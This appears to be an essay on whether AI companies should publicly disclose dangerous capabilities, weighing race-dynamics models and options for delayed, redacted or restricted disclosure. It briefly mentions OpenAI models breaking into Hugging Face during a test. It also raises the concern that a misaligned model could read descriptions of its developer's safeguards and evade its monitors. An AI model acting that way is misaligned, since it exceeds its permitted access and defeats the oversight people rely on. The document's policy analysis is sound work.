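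Anthropic could have kept the method secret and still answered the rumours. On November 26 it could have written that it had found a theoretical weakness in some post-quantum encryption, that no system in use was at risk, and that it would publish the details on November 30. An attacker would have gained almost nothing from such a statement. Anthropic had already taken a similar approach in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained at the top that neither of the two attacks it described, both found with Mythos Preview, affected any system in production.

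Two days after the papers came out, the US government issued an even vaguer notice. Freedom Bunker reports that the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption in use. The agency did not name a company, an algorithm or a discovery. The agency and two other government bodies said in a joint statement the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

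The notice was close to the anonymous government announcement that Ball and Kokotajlo had suggested, and it kept the details from attackers. Operators received practical instructions, such as listing where they use encryption, but could not tell which systems were weakest. Readers also could not tell whether the notice referred to Anthropic's papers, and Freedom Bunker thought it did not. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that build on a result from OpenAI, so Anthropic was not the only possible source.

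### A model of the race

Rival developers may respond to a notice by taking more risks, even if they learn nothing technical from it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), using a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, for enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival winning. If *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

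With two teams that know each other's capability, let the leader be ahead by Δ and choose safety *s*. The follower can overtake only if its own safety is just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be almost *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower is indifferent between the two when:

*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*

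This is the most safety the leader can choose, up to the maximum of 1, before the follower would do better by cutting safety and overtaking. With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows the leader a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. A notice that revealed a close race could therefore be dangerous.

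Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also considered teams that know less. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, two teams each choose *s* = *μ*/(2*e*), where *μ* is the highest capability a team can have. If each team knows only its own capability *c*, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*). In both cases, *s* is again capped at 1. They concluded that information increases the danger. The table shows the average chance of disaster that the formulas give for two teams with *e* = 0.5, when any capability from 0 to *μ* is equally likely.

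| Highest possible capability (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but developers can hardly avoid knowing what their own models can do. A notice would move them from the third column to the fourth, which would reduce the danger in the first two rows and increase it in the last two.

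When capabilities vary little, each team fears that a rival is close behind, and the team that learns it has a lead can be more careful. Most teams assume they can take full safety precautions when capabilities vary a lot, but some stop assuming this once they learn that they are nearly level with a rival.

The effect also depends on what the notice reveals. When *μ* is 1, a leader with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6 if it knows only its own capability. It lowers that level to 0.1 if it learns that its rival's capability is 0.85, and raises it to 1 if it learns that its rival's capability is 0.3.

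Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found the same two opposing effects in a later model, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Revealing capabilities can show rivals that they are far enough apart to be careful, or so close that each is tempted to cut corners. In this model, a small lead raises a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to who wins. People can use this finding to judge whether notices are worth the risk in a particular industry.

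### How well the models fit AI companies

Safety work can slow development. Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and OpenAI paused some of Astra's training. Still, some safety work makes a product better, since customers want a model that follows instructions.

The assumption that one team wins everything fits less well, because several companies currently share the market and one that falls six months behind can still sell its models. It would become more realistic if automated research gave the leader an advantage that nobody could overcome. The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, when no company had won the race.

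Rivals would also learn less from a real notice than Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assume in their model. If a company announces that its AI model has crossed a threshold, rivals learn the minimum it can do, but not how far beyond the threshold it is. However, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also treat capabilities as fixed. If a notice helped the follower narrow the lead from 0.2 to 0.15, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example with *e* = 0.5.

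Most importantly, the model includes neither the public nor a government. Much of the case for notifying the public is that citizens might respond by demanding rules for every developer. If an enforceable law required both teams to keep safety at 0.5 or above, the team that was behind could not overtake the other by going lower. The model is therefore better evidence about what happens if only rivals respond to a notice than about the notice's overall effect.

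### Who already knows

Kokotajlo replies in the AI Futures Project essay that rivals race about as hard as they can anyway. If he is right, a company that is behind has little left to cut from safety in response to a notice.

This doesn't cover the leader, which in the example above becomes careless after learning that a rival is close. If every frontier developer had to give notice, the leader would learn this whenever a follower crossed the same threshold. Notices would do less harm if only the leading company gave them, but the law can't easily impose a duty on whichever company is ahead.

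Kokotajlo's point that the Chinese government would find out through spying anyway is stronger. He adds that much of what he wants companies to publish would not help a rival develop AI faster. For instance, a company can explain why a model is safe without explaining how to train it.

American competitors may know less, since they probably don't have spies inside one another's companies like those the Soviet Union had at Los Alamos. A notice could show them which line of research works and help them persuade investors to pay for it. If they also had access to the model, they could train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Kokotajlo's wider proposals, which include access for ten thousand researchers, would therefore help American competitors much more than announcing only that a model had crossed a threshold.

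But researchers change jobs, investors talk to several companies, and engineers gossip. Developers may already have a good idea of what their rivals have built, while the public can dismiss the same information as hype because no credible source has confirmed it. In that case, citizens would learn much more from a notice than competitors would. The 2026 reports based on unnamed employees make this plausible, though they don't show how much each company knew about the other.

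Even if a notice does help rivals, it is unclear how much that matters for safety. A company with a comfortable lead might slow down to take precautions, as the race model predicts, or it might use the lead to sell more products. A uniform disclosure rule could also hurt companies that guard their secrets well more than careless companies whose secrets have already leaked. Companies that guard their secrets well may be more careful in other ways too.

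### Disclosing less, later or to fewer people

Charnock and colleagues tried to work out what companies could disclose about internal models without causing these harms. They proposed questions in four categories and suggested ways to reduce the risks of answering them. The last column of this table adds what the public would lose.

| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose | Possible harm | Suggested remedy | Cost to the public |
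|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, differences from public models, share of computing power used on internal models | Rivals learn the company's strategy or speed up | A short delay or rounded figures, with exact ones for regulators | People hear late and can't judge the exact pace |
| Use | Tasks, independence from human direction, human review of changes to training | Rivals copy working methods, and the company attracts criticism | A general summary, with details for trusted outsiders | A phrase like "coding assistance" could cover almost anything |
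| Safety measures | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, results of misalignment tests | Attackers learn how to get around the safeguards | A redacted account, with full documents for trusted outsiders | People can't tell a strong safeguard from a weak one |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, plans for incidents | The company is embarrassed by weak practices | A general summary and confidential reviews | Serious failings may stay hidden from the people they endanger |

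They also worry that a misaligned model could read a description of its developer's safeguards and use it to evade them. So they distinguish safeguards, which catch violations, from alignment training, which shapes how the model behaves. Companies can usually describe the training without exposing a weakness, but describing a particular monitor is riskier.

Charnock and colleagues picked out four disclosures that they thought offered large benefits at little risk:

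- which worrying behaviours a company watches for, and how it plans to respond;
- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models;
- which safety measures apply to internal models;
- what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The second of these comes close to a public notice, since their example of a difference is a sudden jump in hacking ability. Its inclusion offers some support for the view that the bare fact is fairly safe to reveal. But for now they would let companies decide what to tell the public and what to tell only regulators, so people outside government might not hear.

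Delaying disclosure is most useful when someone can use the time to remove the danger. Researchers who find a software flaw often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. A new AI capability has no equivalent fix, so a company could always argue for another month. A rule that allowed delay would therefore need a final date. Even a short delay can remove most of a warning's value. OpenAI gave its first notice about Astra 27 days before release, so a permitted delay of 30 days would have left the public with no advance warning.

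Redaction lets a company inform the public on time, but the public can't check what it is told. Charnock and colleagues accept that without access to the models, outsiders may be unable to confirm a report, and a company could understate its risks. To limit this, the company could let an evaluator read the full version and state publicly whether the missing parts would change its conclusions. The company could also say what kind of material it has removed and why. Readers have less reason for suspicion if they know that a company has cut one paragraph about its monitors than if they see an unexplained gap.

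Giving fuller detail to regulators and evaluators keeps it from most attackers and lets someone check the company's claims. The public then depends on those people to be competent, to speak up and to keep secrets. Leaks become more likely as more people learn the details. If each reader independently has a 2% chance of leaking, there is a 33% chance that at least one of 20 will leak, and a 70% chance with 60. Basis Desk reported that Drake blamed the encryption rumours on a review circle that was too large and used Slack rather than a more secure messaging service.

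Advance readers can also profit from what they know. While Bitcoin's price was falling, those who had read Anthropic's draft could tell that the rumours about Bitcoin were wrong, and could have bought some cheaply. There is no evidence that any of them did. A company can reduce the temptation by forbidding advance readers to trade on the information, keeping the group small and telling everyone else soon afterwards. It can tell the public immediately which systems are not affected, because an attacker has little use for that information.
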